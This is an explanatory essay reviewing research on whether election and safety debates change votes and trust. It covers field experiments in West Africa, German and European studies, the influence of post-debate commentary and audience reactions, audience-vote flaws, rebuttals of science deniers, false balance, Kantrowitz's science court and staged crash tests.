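Debates can only have these effects if the candidates attend. For Sierra Leone's presidential elections of 2007 and 2012, no host managed to get both main candidates into the same debate. *Who Debates, Who Wins?* (Bowles and Larreguy, 2025) describes a nationwide experiment in Liberia, where organisers feared that few candidates would come and researchers randomly varied which candidates got extra encouragement to attend. A favourite has little to gain from being compared with rivals on equal terms. If favourites can decline, the debates that take place will tend to be the ones they considered safe, and studies of those debates may understate the effect of a debate with a reluctant participant.

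### What German viewers show

Studies report large debate effects in Germany, a rich country with plenty of political news. *All I do is win, no matter what?* (Waldvogel, König and Wagschal, 2023) analyses surveys and second-by-second reactions from 5,660 people who followed the 2017 television duel between the candidates for chancellor. Viewers who liked a candidate's performance during the debate were considerably more likely to shift their voting intention towards that candidate. Identifying with a rival party made this shift less likely, but a good performance could still win viewers over unless their identification was very strong.

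That analysis compares viewers with other viewers. Those who approved of what Martin Schulz was saying moved towards his party, but the analysis does not show that the debate caused this, because people already moving towards a party will approve of more of what its candidate says.

In pooled surveys from the German debates of 2002, 2005 and 2009, which included people who hadn't watched, watching was associated with a higher likelihood of voting, especially among those with little interest in politics, and with considerable differences in party choice. Some viewers seemed to become firmer in their preference and others seemed to change it, with the largest effects among independents. In Ghana, by contrast, partisans shifted but uncommitted voters did not.

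But the German viewers had selected themselves, and researchers can adjust only for the differences their questionnaire measured. Le Pennec and Pons avoid this problem by using interview dates, which don't depend on whether someone likes politics. Their data include the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017, and within each country they estimated positive effects for some debates and negative effects for others. Where the two methods disagree about lasting changes in votes, theirs deserves more weight, although it can't rule out the short-lived shifts that the German viewers reported on the night of the debate.

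### The two Eurovision debates

Debates should have a good chance of influencing voters in European Parliament elections, because voters are less attached to parties than in national elections. Few people also knew the lead candidates for president of the European Commission in 2014, when the European parties named them for the first time. Only about 18% of citizens recognised Jean-Claude Juncker, who became president.

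In *This time it's different*, young people who watched the 2014 Eurovision debate, named for being carried by broadcasters across Europe, became more involved in politics and more supportive of the European Union. They were student volunteers, and the researchers state that they represent neither their countries nor young voters in general. The debate's real audience was very small, so its overall effect on Europe can't have been large.

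Five years later, Goldberg's *TV debates in EP election campaigns* tested whether the second Eurovision debate affected voting, using a panel of ordinary citizens in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Spain and the Netherlands. About 6,500 of them answered questions in the four days after the debate, and the researchers also surveyed them in April and after the election. A little over a quarter had seen at least some of the debate.

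After the analysis adjusted for people's interest in politics and whether they had already meant to vote, those who had watched were about 2.7 percentage points *less* likely to vote. The drop appeared only among people with above-average interest in the EU. Goldberg suggests that the debate's strict speaking times and simultaneous translation may have disappointed them, or that their likelihood of voting was already so high that it could only fall. The effect also may not be real. With only basic adjustments, the estimate for watching was slightly positive, and a result whose sign depends on the adjustments is unreliable.

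The effect on party choice quickly faded to almost nothing. Just after the debate, people who thought Frans Timmermans or Margrethe Vestager had won were more likely to say they would vote for a party from that candidate's European group. After the election, less than two weeks later, neither link was statistically significant, though Vestager's came close (p = .074).

The format may have made an effect on votes less likely. There were six candidates, five of them broadly pro-European, and a Spanish viewer who was impressed by Vestager had to work out which Spanish party sat with hers in Brussels. Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021) followed the reactions of 157 people to a debate before the same election and found that party identification guided them much less than it normally does. They relied more on ideology and their opinions of the candidates. That should make viewers more open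 to persuasion, but it also weakens the connection between the person they liked and a name on the ballot paper.

### Why the results disagree

| Event | Who watched | Measured outcome | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 debates in seven countries | Viewers and non-viewers together | Whether voting intention matched the later vote | 1–3 days after | No effect |
| Ghana, 2016 | People picked at random, on a phone | Ratings of candidates, voting intention | At once, and for a tenth after 2 days | Small gains, largest for minor parties; mostly gone after 2 days |
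| Sierra Leone, 2012 | Crowds at places picked at random | Official votes | Up to 5 weeks after | +3.5 points for the best debaters |
| Germany, 2017 | People who followed the duel | Change in voting intention | Around the debate | Strong link with liking the performance |
| Eurovision, 2014 | Student volunteers | Involvement, support for the EU | Soon after | Both rose |
| Eurovision, 2019 | People who chose to watch | Turnout, party choice | Within days, and after the election | Turnout slightly lower; party effects gone |

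Comparing any two rows can't isolate a cause because too many things differ between them, so comparisons within a single study are more useful. For instance, the 2014 and 2019 Eurovision studies differ in the outcome measured, the kind of viewer and the delay, and any of these could explain why one found gains and the other didn't.

One explanation is that opinions change more easily than votes. The tablet experiment in Sierra Leone supports this, since partial information changed people's views of the candidates but not their votes. In Ghana, too, partisans' opinion of the opponent improved, but only about 2 in 100 said they would switch to another party. Still, the full debate in Sierra Leone did change votes, and Le Pennec and Pons found no effect on beliefs about candidates either, so the choice of outcome can't be the full explanation.

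Perhaps debates matter mainly when the speakers are little known. In Ghana, minor-party candidates gained more than twice as much as candidates in general. Goldberg describes a Slovak study by Baboš and Világi that compared the 2014 Eurovision debate with a national debate in 2016. Only the Eurovision debate, whose speakers were unfamiliar, affected which candidates people preferred. However, Le Pennec and Pons show that challengers and small parties gain support over a campaign but find no sign that debates contribute. In addition, the candidates who benefited briefly in 2019 were among the better known of the six.

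Unfamiliarity with a candidate seems to increase a debate's effect most where people have few other ways to learn about the candidate. In Sierra Leone, fewer than one household in ten had a television and only one voter in four could name a single duty of a member of parliament. In Germany or Canada, newspapers widely cover a newcomer to national politics within a week, whether or not there is a debate. Supplying information where it is scarce does not always affect voters. Bidwell and colleagues cite a coordinated set of information campaigns in six developing-country elections that had no overall effect. Debates may work better because the candidates speak for themselves, and a politician finds it harder to dismiss a film of his own answers than a scorecard from an outside group.

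Studies that show people a debate may also overstate its effect when people can choose whether to watch, because those who would never have chosen to watch have more to learn from it. But the largest effect on actual votes comes from the Sierra Leone screenings, where the official returns include everyone who voted at the polling centre, whether or not they came to see the film. Including non-viewers in the average also can't conceal a large lasting effect of the 56 debates. About 65% of respondents said they had watched debates. If only they were affected, the upper limit of 0.5 points for everyone becomes about 0.8 points for viewers, or a little more, since not all of them saw every debate. In New York, researchers encouraged a random selection of 505 voters to watch a mayoral debate in 2005. More people watched, but their opinions of the candidates did not change significantly.

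Time since the debate explains more. Studies that question people on the night usually find an effect. For example, *Examining the normative and persuasive effects of televised U.S. Senate debates* (Bramlett, 2021) found that viewers' candidate evaluations and voting intentions changed between questioning before and after a 2018 debate. A laboratory study of the last presidential debate of 2004 found large immediate effects on 145 people. Le Pennec and Pons suggest that they found no effect one to three days after debates because such effects fade quickly. The studies that questioned the same people again later also found that most of the effect had gone, after two days in Ghana and in less than two weeks in the 2019 panel.

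Yet in Sierra Leone the effect lasted for several weeks, so time alone can't explain why it fades elsewhere. The difference is what people hear after the debate. By the next day, German and American viewers are getting [commentary on who won](#), rival advertisements and other news, while villagers in Sierra Leone may have heard little about the candidates after the cinema left.

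## Who decides who won, and does that verdict change trust?

Election debates have no official score, so on television a commentator usually declares a winner within minutes. In Aalberg and Jenssen's Norwegian study, the party that "won" a debate gained credibility on the issue debated. If viewers adopt the commentator's verdict, the commentator can change how much they trust a party on an issue such as pensions without offering any argument about it.

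Campaigns act as if the verdict on who won a debate matters. After one of the 2004 debates between George W. Bush and John Kerry, Kerry announced an advertisement claiming that Bush had lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Final Debate Judged a Tie -- and ‘Wonkfest’* describes the ad as little more than a news release, since it ran a few times in Des Moines and then disappeared. It was aimed mainly at journalists, who might repeat the claim for free.

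### Same debate, different commentary

To isolate the effect of a verdict, researchers have to keep the debate the same and change what people hear about it. Fridkin, Kenney and colleagues did this with the last Bush-Kerry debate of 2004 in *Capturing the Power of a Campaign Event* (2007). One group saw only the debate, a second also watched 20 minutes of NBC commentary, and a third also spent 20 minutes reading commentary on CNN's website. According to Washington Monthly, the debate-only and CNN groups tended to think Kerry had won, while the NBC group tended to think Bush had.

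All three groups had heard the same answers from the same two men. However, the debate was close, as the Los Angeles Times headline suggests, and a small influence can reverse a close verdict. The NBC and CNN groups also got different content through different media, since one watched people talking and the other read text, so the experiment can't show whether the content or the medium made the difference.

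Commentators base their verdicts partly on the debate itself. The Dish's *The Post-Debate Spin* (2012) quotes Erik Voeten's caution that the candidates' performance influences what the media say about it. Fridkin and colleagues conclude that both the candidates' arguments and the instant analysis influenced citizens.

Gross, Porter and Wood (2019), in *Identifying Media Effects Through Low-Cost, Multiwave Field Experiments*, ran an experiment in people's homes. About a week before the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and then randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups watched the debate and half an hour of commentary, one on Fox News, which leans right, and the other on MSNBC, which leans left. Two more watched the debate on one of those channels but turned it off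 before the commentary. The fifth watched the debate on C-SPAN, a public affairs channel, with no commentary.

Later that night, participants rated the candidates from 0 to 100 on qualities such as persuasiveness. Those who had watched MSNBC's commentary rated Clinton higher, and those who had watched Fox's rated Trump higher. Watching the debate on either channel without the commentary seemed to make little difference. Porter, interviewed for Niskanen Center's *How Presidential Debates Influence Voters* (2019), calls the effects "all pretty small" and says the researchers never found an effect on vote choice. A week later, Fox's commentary still lowered support for Clinton among moderate Democrats, and MSNBC's still raised it among moderate Republicans. These effects lasted longer than the average gain in Ghana did.

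Watching the commentary may have a larger effect than the study measured, because not everyone followed instructions. When shown pictures of presenters and asked which ones they had seen, about 33% of participants assigned to Fox's commentary picked Megyn Kelly, who had appeared in it, but so did 13% of those who were supposed to have switched off. But few people ordinarily watch a 90-minute debate followed by half an hour of analysis, so Porter treats the results as an upper limit on what such programmes can do.

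It is less clear which channel's commentary had more influence. KPBS's *Who Do You Think Won The Debate?* (2016), a report on the early results, stresses that Republicans who saw MSNBC's commentary were more likely to think Clinton had won than Republicans who saw Fox's or none. Nearly all Democrats thought she had won, whatever they watched. But in the later interview, Porter describes Fox as the exception and says MSNBC's viewers judged the winner much as people who saw no commentary did. The safer finding, which both accounts support, is that the two channels' audiences came away with different impressions.

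Right after the debate, Fox also broadcast a friendly interview with Trump by Sean Hannity. Fox's viewers may have warmed to Trump because of what he said there rather than because anyone told them he had won.

In most groups, the share of people who named Clinton the winner, as most of the media did, grew over the following week. Some may have changed their minds, while others may just have learned the accepted answer. Porter says the researchers weren't sure whether people answer this question with their own opinion or the media's. That is one reason the researchers also asked about specific qualities.

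Commentary can also change what viewers think about. PsyPost's *media coverage influences value of presidential debates for viewers* (2012) describes two studies in which young Americans watched debate clips and then read coverage. Those whose coverage treated the debate as a competition thought less about policy than those whose coverage focused on its substance. A viewer may remember mainly that Kerry won and have no new opinion of his health plan.

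### A line drawn by the experimenter

Some broadcasters show a verdict during the debate. They give a small group of undecided voters dials to turn to show whether they like what they hear, and the average appears on screen as a moving line, often called "the worm". In *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone*, Schechner describes a 2008 debate in which CNN showed the reactions of 25 voters in Columbus, Ohio, live to about 9.2 million viewers.

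The line contains no arguments, so it is a cleaner test of a verdict's influence than half an hour of Fox News. In *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) added a fake line to the live broadcast of the last British leaders' debate of 2010, between Gordon Brown, David Cameron and Nick Clegg. They randomly divided 150 students between two lecture theatres and told them the study was about memory. Davis sat in his office and pressed keys to move a baseline line up and down so that it seemed to respond to the speakers. A program then made two versions. In one room, the line favoured Brown by rising more steeply and falling less steeply when he spoke, and doing the reverse when his rivals spoke. In the other, it favoured Clegg in the same way.

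Afterwards, the researchers asked who had won, "putting aside your own party preferences".

| Leader named as winner | Line favoured Brown | Line favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| Cameron | 13% | 4% |

Larger polls showed Cameron winning, but the line was biased against him in both rooms. When Davis and colleagues asked 61 other students from the same campus the next day, their answers were spread much more evenly. The comparison is rough, because those students had chosen to watch and had a night to hear the news, but it suggests that the line hurt Cameron as well as helping the other two.

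The line influenced the students' preference for prime minister as well as their verdict. Just over a third had no preferred prime minister before the debate, and only 10% had none afterwards. Most of the undecided moved towards the leader their line favoured. The line also had a significant effect among students who had named a preference at the start, and on the verdicts of those who said they disagreed with it.

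Davis and colleagues also claim to have influenced voting intentions, but their evidence does not show this. They asked students how much the debate would influence their vote, and over half answered 5 or more on a scale from 1 to 7. This shows that students thought the debate mattered to their vote, not that the line had changed whom they would vote for. The researchers also could not find out whether any effect lasted, because they had to tell the students about the deception before the students left.

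Another problem is that each version of the line was shown in only one room, where the 75 viewers could hear each other laugh or groan. A few enthusiastic Clegg supporters in the second theatre might have swayed their neighbours regardless of the line. The significance tests assume that the students' answers were independent, which they may not have been. A few vocal supporters are unlikely to explain a gap of 44 percentage points in Clegg's share, but the line's true effect could be much smaller than that.

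### Laughter, applause and dials

Other people's audible reactions do have an influence of their own, though. *Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments on audience reactions to presidential debates. In the first two, some participants watched an intact debate. Others watched a version without the candidates' one-liners, or a version that kept the one-liners but cut the audience's reaction to them. The last version matters most here because only the audience's reaction differs from the intact debate.

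The third experiment used a line like the one in London. Davis and colleagues explain that groups of 15 to 20 people turned their own dials while watching parts of a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. They also saw a line that supposedly showed their group's average opinion, but the researchers had programmed it to favour one candidate. Participants thought that whichever candidate the line favoured had performed better. In the fourth experiment, participants watched the last debate of an ongoing campaign alongside people whom the researchers had told how to react.

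Audience reactions caused large shifts in judgments of performance in all four experiments. The 1984 debate was an easy case, since participants presumably knew who had won that election and had no vote to cast in it. The fourth experiment and the London one are harder to dismiss on those grounds. Fein and colleagues think viewers use other people's reactions as information because debates are ambiguous. This is often sensible, since people who laugh at an answer about the deficit may know something about the deficit that the viewer doesn't. But the reactions can mislead when the others know no more than the viewer, or when someone has edited the laughter.

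A positive reaction may help less than a negative one hurts. In an experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, people watched clips from a German talent show with a line showing a positive, neutral or negative reaction. The negative line lowered their ratings of the performance, but the positive line had no more effect than the neutral one. We can't tell from the political experiments whether the same is true of debates, because each line favoured one candidate and disfavoured another.

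### From the verdict to trust on an issue

These experiments leave little doubt that outsiders can change who people think won. They offer much less evidence about issue credibility, which none of them reports. Gross and colleagues came closest by asking whether each candidate had "command of the issues", but that question covers all issues at once. Davis and colleagues asked which leader's economic policies appealed most and who seemed most sincere and trustworthy, but their article doesn't report the answers to either question.

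The Norwegian study did measure issue credibility, but it did not randomize which party viewers thought had won. Trust may therefore have shaped the verdict, since people who already trust a party tend to think it won. In London, 75% of students who already preferred Clegg named him the winner, and 60% of those who already preferred Brown named Brown. Prior preference predicted the verdict better than the manipulated line did.

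In a direct test, researchers would show everyone the same debate about, say, pensions, then tell a random half that one party had won in a poll and the other half that its rival had. They would ask participants how competent each party was on pensions before the debate, afterwards, and a few weeks later. Until someone runs this test, the best guess is that a verdict has a small effect on credibility, since half an hour of openly partisan commentary had only small effects on opinions of the candidates. Any trust gained this way is also unlikely to be better placed, because viewers in London would have followed Davis's line whichever candidate it favoured.

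### When the audience votes

Some organisers avoid relying on commentators by asking the audience to vote before and after the debate. Jørgensen, Kock and Rørbech studied persuasion in 37 televised Danish debates where a representative audience voted this way, looking for features of speech that went with gaining votes.

Such a study can't show that the features caused the gains, because debaters choose how they speak. If those who gained votes gave more concrete examples, the examples may have persuaded people, or the side with the better case may have had more examples to give. A skilled debater may also use examples and have a pleasant voice, in which case the voice could have won the votes. Also, 37 debates is a small sample for this purpose, because the more features researchers test, the more likely one is to seem important by chance.

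Most audience votes, including those at public debates about AI, are much less careful than the Danish ones. Suppose 200 people come to a town hall to hear the battery company's engineer and a fire officer debate whether the company's batteries are safe to charge indoors.

| Vote | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) | +10 points |
| Not safe | 110 (55%) | 120 (60%) | +5 points |
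| Undecided | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) | −15 points |

Many organisers give the win to the side with the larger swing, so the company wins. It can truthfully announce this the next morning, although 60% of the audience still reject its claim, 30% accept it and 10% are undecided.

Counting the swing makes sense because counting only the final votes would reward whichever side was more popular at the start. But the swing favors the side that starts with less support. A side that starts at 20% can gain up to 80 points, while one that starts at 90% can gain at most 10, however well it argues.

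The swing is also easy to fake. Suppose that 20 of the engineer's colleagues, a tenth of the audience, reverse the result by voting "not safe" the first time and "safe" the second. Without this trick, the first vote would have been 60 safe, 90 not safe and 50 undecided. Measured from that vote, the engineer gained nobody overall, while the fire officer gained 30 people, or 15 points.

The result can also shift without anyone cheating. Suppose that 40 of the 200 vote "safe" at the start and nobody changes their mind, but 67 of the others leave before the second vote. The company's share again rises from 20% to 30%, because its 40 votes are now out of 133. Latecomers who vote only at the end can cause the same problem.

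Even an honest count describes only the people who came, who may be mostly the company's employees or neighbours who have had a fire. This problem is much worse in open online polls, because anyone can vote and supporters can share the link. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some people cited such polls as proof that Trump had won, while proper surveys favoured Clinton, according to Quartz's *who won the first presidential debate depends on which network you watched*.

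Organisers could fix much of this cheaply. If they number the ballots, they can count only the people who voted twice and publish how many moved in each direction. A net gain of 20 votes might mean 20 people were persuaded and nobody was put off, or 50 were persuaded and 30 put off, which is a much more divided reaction. Organisers could also invite a random sample of residents and ask them whether they accept the company's claim and how competent they think the company is. Numbered ballots won't catch supporters who lie in the first vote, but supporters have less reason to lie if they haven't been told about the second.

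## What happens to trust when the debate is about whether something is safe?

Unlike most election debates, a dispute about whether a vaccine or a battery is safe often has a correct answer, but viewers can rarely check it. Suppose an engineer says his battery passed an overcharging test, and a fire officer says the test was too gentle. A viewer can't repeat the test and doesn't know how harsh such tests normally are. She can ask whether each argument makes sense, but beyond that she has to judge the two speakers and guess what other experts think.

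Public opinion about whether something is safe can differ widely from expert opinion. According to an opinion piece in IPS Journal, only 37% of Americans believed in 2014 that genetically modified foods were safe, compared with roughly 88% of scientists surveyed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Researchers have found signs that a debate can narrow a gap like this by letting people hear the evidence, or widen it by making a fringe view look like one of two respectable positions.

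### A denier whom nobody answers

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch of the University of Erfurt ran six online experiments with 1,773 people to find out how much damage a "science denier", someone who rejects well-established findings, does in a public discussion, and whether answering them helps. They published the results in Nature Human Behaviour in 2019.

Five of the experiments were about a vaccine against dysomeria, a disease the researchers had invented so that nobody would already have an opinion about its vaccine. The other was about climate change. In the first experiment, 112 German students listened to a radio discussion. The others used written versions. The largest had 921 participants, all in the United States.

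The denier demanded that the vaccine be 100% safe and questioned whether people could trust the health authorities. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the discussion. In one, nobody replied. In another, an advocate for science answered the denier's claims, for example by describing the vaccine's safety record. In a third, the advocate exposed the denier's technique of demanding the impossible, pointing out that nobody can guarantee 100% safety even for aspirin. In the last, the advocate did both. Participants reported their attitude to vaccination (or climate action) and their intention to act on it before and after the discussion.

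The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.5 would take someone from the middle of the audience to about the 31st percentile.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before (all versions) | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Any reply, compared with no reply | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Answering the content, compared with not doing so | +0.21 | +0.33 |
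| Exposing the technique, compared with not doing so | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Both kinds of reply, compared with only one | +0.14 | +0.09 |

The middle two effects look smaller than the effect of any reply because their comparison groups include people who heard the other kind of reply. The effect in the last row could easily be due to chance. Schmid and Betsch conclude that advocates can use either strategy and don't need to prepare both, although the data don't rule out a modest benefit from combining them.

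Deniers did the most damage when no one answered them, but answering them did not usually undo all of it. In five of the six experiments, the discussion tended to leave people less favourable than before, even with an advocate present. The researchers warn advocates not to expect too much.

Schmid and Betsch had also worried that a rebuttal might backfire among people whose beliefs it threatened, but they found no sign of this. An unanswered denier had more influence on people with little confidence in vaccines and on American conservatives, and a reply also helped these groups the most. Either kind of reply made a difference of about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100 for conservatives, compared with 5 to 7 points for liberals. Scientific American stressed this result, but Schmid and Betsch call their comparisons between groups only suggestive, because they had not chosen the size of the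 experiments with those comparisons in mind.

The experiments lacked a control group that heard no discussion, so the overall fall is less certain than the differences between the versions. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the discussion, so they could not tell whether the effects fade, as those of election debates often do. The advocate also had an easier job than a real one would, because they had a prepared answer to each argument and the opponent never interrupted.

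Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, repeated the comparison with written social media discussions. Their four experiments involved 3,226 Americans, and three included a version in which nobody replied to the science denier. An unanswered denier who kept a neutral tone lowered both attitudes and intentions about vaccination by a little over half a standard deviation. For genetically modified food, attitudes fell by 0.54 standard deviations and the intention to buy it by 0.35. In the largest vaccination experiment, a polite reply left people 6 or 7 points out of 100 more favourable than no reply. This makes the basic result fairly solid, but it is not an independent replication, because Schmid worked on both papers and reused much of the material.

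Schmid and Werner also tested replies full of insults, swear words and capital letters. These worked nearly as well as polite ones, even though participants thought the advocates who used them were less competent. An advocate can therefore win support for a vaccine while losing the audience's respect, which matters if she has to speak for the health authorities again.

### Warning viewers about false balance

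Issue credibility differs from attitudes and intentions. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) came closer to measuring it in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. In two of their three laboratory experiments, they asked participants whether they thought the vaccine was safe and effective, and whether they were confident that public authorities were deciding in the community's best interest. The average of these answers fell after a discussion with a denier, but fell less when an advocate replied. The researchers published only this average, so trust in the authorities may have changed more or less than trust in the vaccine.

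The experiments mainly tested whether a broadcaster could protect viewers by indicating how much evidence each side had. The 887 participants, nearly all of them students, watched a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine. Some saw three advocates and three deniers, while others saw five advocates and one denier. In the second and third experiments, some also read a short text beforehand about false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one of them.

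Outnumbering the denier made no reliable difference in any of the experiments. Inattention doesn't explain this, because about 80% of participants in the later experiments remembered exactly how many advocates there were. In the first two experiments, only one of the advocates spoke. In the third, all of them spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them. Five real scientists would probably make more arguments than one, and the experiments didn't test the effect of those extra arguments.

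In the second experiment, the warning reduced the damage to attitudes, intentions and confidence. In the third, it protected intentions and confidence, but its effect on attitudes was not significant. The warning helped whether or not an advocate replied, even though it never told viewers that the discussion they were about to see was unbalanced. A reply helped more. Where both had a significant effect, the reply explained two to seven times as much of the variation in people's answers as the warning did.

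### How two experts can hide a consensus

Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave people newspaper articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Some articles presented only the dominant expert view that there is no link, and others balanced it with claims that there is one. Readers of the balanced articles saw more disagreement and less certainty among experts than the other readers did.

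These readers had only the article to rely on, so they might have done better if they had known how many experts were on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this by giving everyone the exact numbers. He used statements that a panel of leading American economists had already judged. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was almost evenly split on whether raising the minimum wage would noticeably hurt low-skilled workers' chances of finding a job: 38% agreed and 36% disagreed.

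All 393 participants saw percentages showing how much economists agreed on one of four statements. Some also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, with a label explaining how the comments had been chosen. On the two statements with a strong consensus, people who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists, even though the percentages already showed how much there was. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the two divisive statements, the comments made little difference.

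The effect was modest, and clearest when Koehler asked for a general impression of agreement. When he asked how many of 20 further economists would agree, the distortion was too small to distinguish from chance. In three similar experiments with film reviews, people who read the best and worst reviews alongside a full count of the verdicts were slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. In one experiment, they gave the acclaimed films an average of 88.4 out of 100 instead of 90.0.

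Koehler suspects that a video of two experts arguing would distort people's impressions more than two written sentences would. That seems likely, since viewers would spend an hour watching the disagreement and a few seconds reading a percentage. But earlier results on false balance were mixed. In one study Koehler describes, a quotation from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In another, conflicting articles made readers more uncertain about one issue and less uncertain about another.

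Saying where most experts stand still helps, even if it doesn't remove the distortion. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to deniers after reading a statement about the expert consensus. Koehler also cites a study of the autism claim in which numbers offset false balance better when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

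### Should a scientist or a company accept the debate?

People who refuse such debates usually argue that taking part gives the opponent unearned status and makes a settled question look open. The false-balance experiments support the second claim. They didn't measure whether the dissenting expert gained credibility, but the worry is reasonable, since two Belgian party leaders who appeared together on defence both gained.

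People who accept argue that the denier will speak anyway, and that an unanswered denier does more harm. Schmid's experiments support them.

These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Koehler compared two conflicting comments with no comments, while Schmid and his colleagues compared a denier who gets a reply with a denier who doesn't. For an advocate whose claim is true, the best outcome is probably no debate, followed by a debate in which she replies to the denier. The worst is a debate in which nobody replies. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend taking part unless refusing would get the debate cancelled.

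Whether a scientist should agree to debate a vaccine denier depends on how likely the event is to go ahead without her. Suppose the denier would lower viewers' confidence in a vaccine by 9 points if she stayed away and by 3 if she were there to respond. If the audience is the same size either way, refusing is better only if the programme has less than a one-in-three chance of going ahead without her. If her presence would double the audience, attending does twice as much damage, and refusing is better if that chance is below two in three. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning a famous scientist might sensibly turn down an obscure podcast and still accept an invitation from a national broadcaster that has already booked the denier.

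The World Health Organization's European office advises a similar compromise. According to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, the advice is that speakers should avoid giving deniers centre stage but rebut them with facts or by exposing their techniques.

This reasoning is much harder to apply to a company defending its own product. The case for refusing to debate assumes that independent experts already agree and that a debate could obscure their agreement. If nobody outside the battery company has tested its batteries, there is no such agreement, so the company can't complain of false balance when a fire officer gets half the airtime. Refusing may also look like an admission that something is wrong. The experiments didn't test this, because none compared an advocate who was never invited with one known to have declined.

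They also never tested a critic who was right, so anything that reduced the denier's influence left trust better placed. But suppose the company's batteries really do catch fire. Its engineer could still accuse the fire officer of demanding impossible safety, and the company could still warn viewers that television gives fringe critics too much attention. Both tactics might work just as well against a correct critic as against a wrong one. It would be easy to test this by inventing two vaccines, giving one a good safety record and the other a bad one, and seeing whether the same replies and warnings protect trust in both.

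### Kantrowitz's science court

A broadcaster can tell viewers where the weight of evidence lies only if someone has worked it out. For many new technologies, nobody has done so in a way that both sides accept. In 1967, the American physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz wrote in the journal Science proposing an institution to do this, which became known as the science court.

He wanted to separate the scientific part of a public decision from the political and moral parts, and to separate the people who judge the evidence from the people who argue for a side. In 1976, a government task force that he chaired published a more detailed procedure:

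1. Each side appoints an expert advocate, called a case manager, who lists the factual statements that the side's case depends on.
2. Each case manager accepts or challenges the other's statements, and a mediator tries to settle the differences.
3. The case managers present evidence on the statements still in dispute and cross-examine each other.
4. The judges, who are capable scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the matter, publish their conclusions about those statements. They can also conclude that nobody knows yet and say what research is needed.

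The judges would not recommend policies. They might rule on how often a battery catches fire when someone overcharges it, but not on whether shops should be allowed to sell it.

This design deals with several weaknesses of a televised debate. Cross-examination lets the experts attack each other's reasons in detail, which most viewers could not do, and the verdict comes from people who understand the evidence. The early steps would also reveal how much the two sides agree on, which a broadcaster has little reason to show. But viewers would still spend most of the hearing watching two experts disagree, and Koehler's results suggest that a published ruling would only partly correct the impression of disagreement. Judging by Nyhan's experiments on testimony, calling the institution a court probably wouldn't make its rulings much more convincing.

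The idea attracted a lot of interest in the 1970s, but the federal government never set up a science court. The best-known attempt was in Minnesota, where two electricity co-operatives were building a high-voltage line across farmland to carry power from North Dakota. Farmers were losing land to the line and feared it would harm their health and their animals. In 1977, Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the health and safety questions. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the region needed the line at all. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never met. The co-operatives finished the line, and protesters pulled down several of its towers.

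Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin had objected that facts and values do not separate as cleanly as the proposal requires. The Minnesota dispute illustrates one form of this objection, that choosing the question is itself a political decision. A ruling that the line was harmless to cows would have suited the co-operatives, because it would have left out most of what angered the farmers.

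Values also affect the answers. Suppose 3 out of 10,000 batteries catch fire when overcharged, compared with 1 out of 10,000 of an older model. A difference that small could be due to chance. Two judges can agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much proof is enough. One who mainly fears that someone's flat will burn down might call the difference evidence of a danger, while one who mainly fears banning a good product might call it inconclusive.

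Kantrowitz's defenders can reply that the judges could publish the numbers and how uncertain they are, and leave that choice to politicians. This works for a narrow statement such as the fire rate, and a ruling on it could stop one side from repeating something false. It helps the viewer less if she wants to know whether the battery is safe to charge in her hallway, because the answer depends partly on how much risk she is willing to accept.

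## What do staged public tests of safety convince people of?

A staged test seems to make experts unnecessary because anyone can see the result, whereas a science court would have asked the public to accept the experts' ruling. Sir Walter Marshall, chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, took this view in July 1984, just after a train hit one of the board's nuclear fuel containers at 100 miles an hour. He said on camera that the public had refused to take the experts' word and had wanted to see it done. Of anyone who still had doubts, he said "they're not going to be convinced by anything" (quoted in Collins and Pinch, 2002, *Crash!*).

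The sociologist Harry Collins thought viewers had less reason to be convinced than Marshall supposed. His 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, compared the train crash with another crash staged the same year, in which American agencies destroyed an airliner to test a safer fuel. Collins argued that viewers should not have treated either crash as an experiment, although both looked like one.

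### Experiments and displays

Collins uses the word "experiment" for a test whose result is uncertain beforehand and that experts can dispute afterwards. Suppose a laboratory drives a nail into a battery and nothing happens. A critic can object that the nail was too thin or the battery half empty. It would be easier to judge whether the test could reveal a dangerous battery if we already knew whether this one was dangerous, but the test was supposed to find that out. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. Scientists usually get out of it slowly, by arguing, repeating the work and coming to agree on what a competent test looks like.

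A display comes after that work, when the organiser expects a particular result and arranges the event so that lay viewers see only one meaning in it. Michael Faraday, one of Collins's examples, struggled with his electrical experiments in the basement of the Royal Institution and took them up to the lecture theatre once he could make them work every time.

A staged demonstration can be honest. A chemistry teacher who has practised a reaction, for example, still shows her pupils something true. Staging becomes a problem when experts still disagree about a question and the audience thinks the demonstration settles it.

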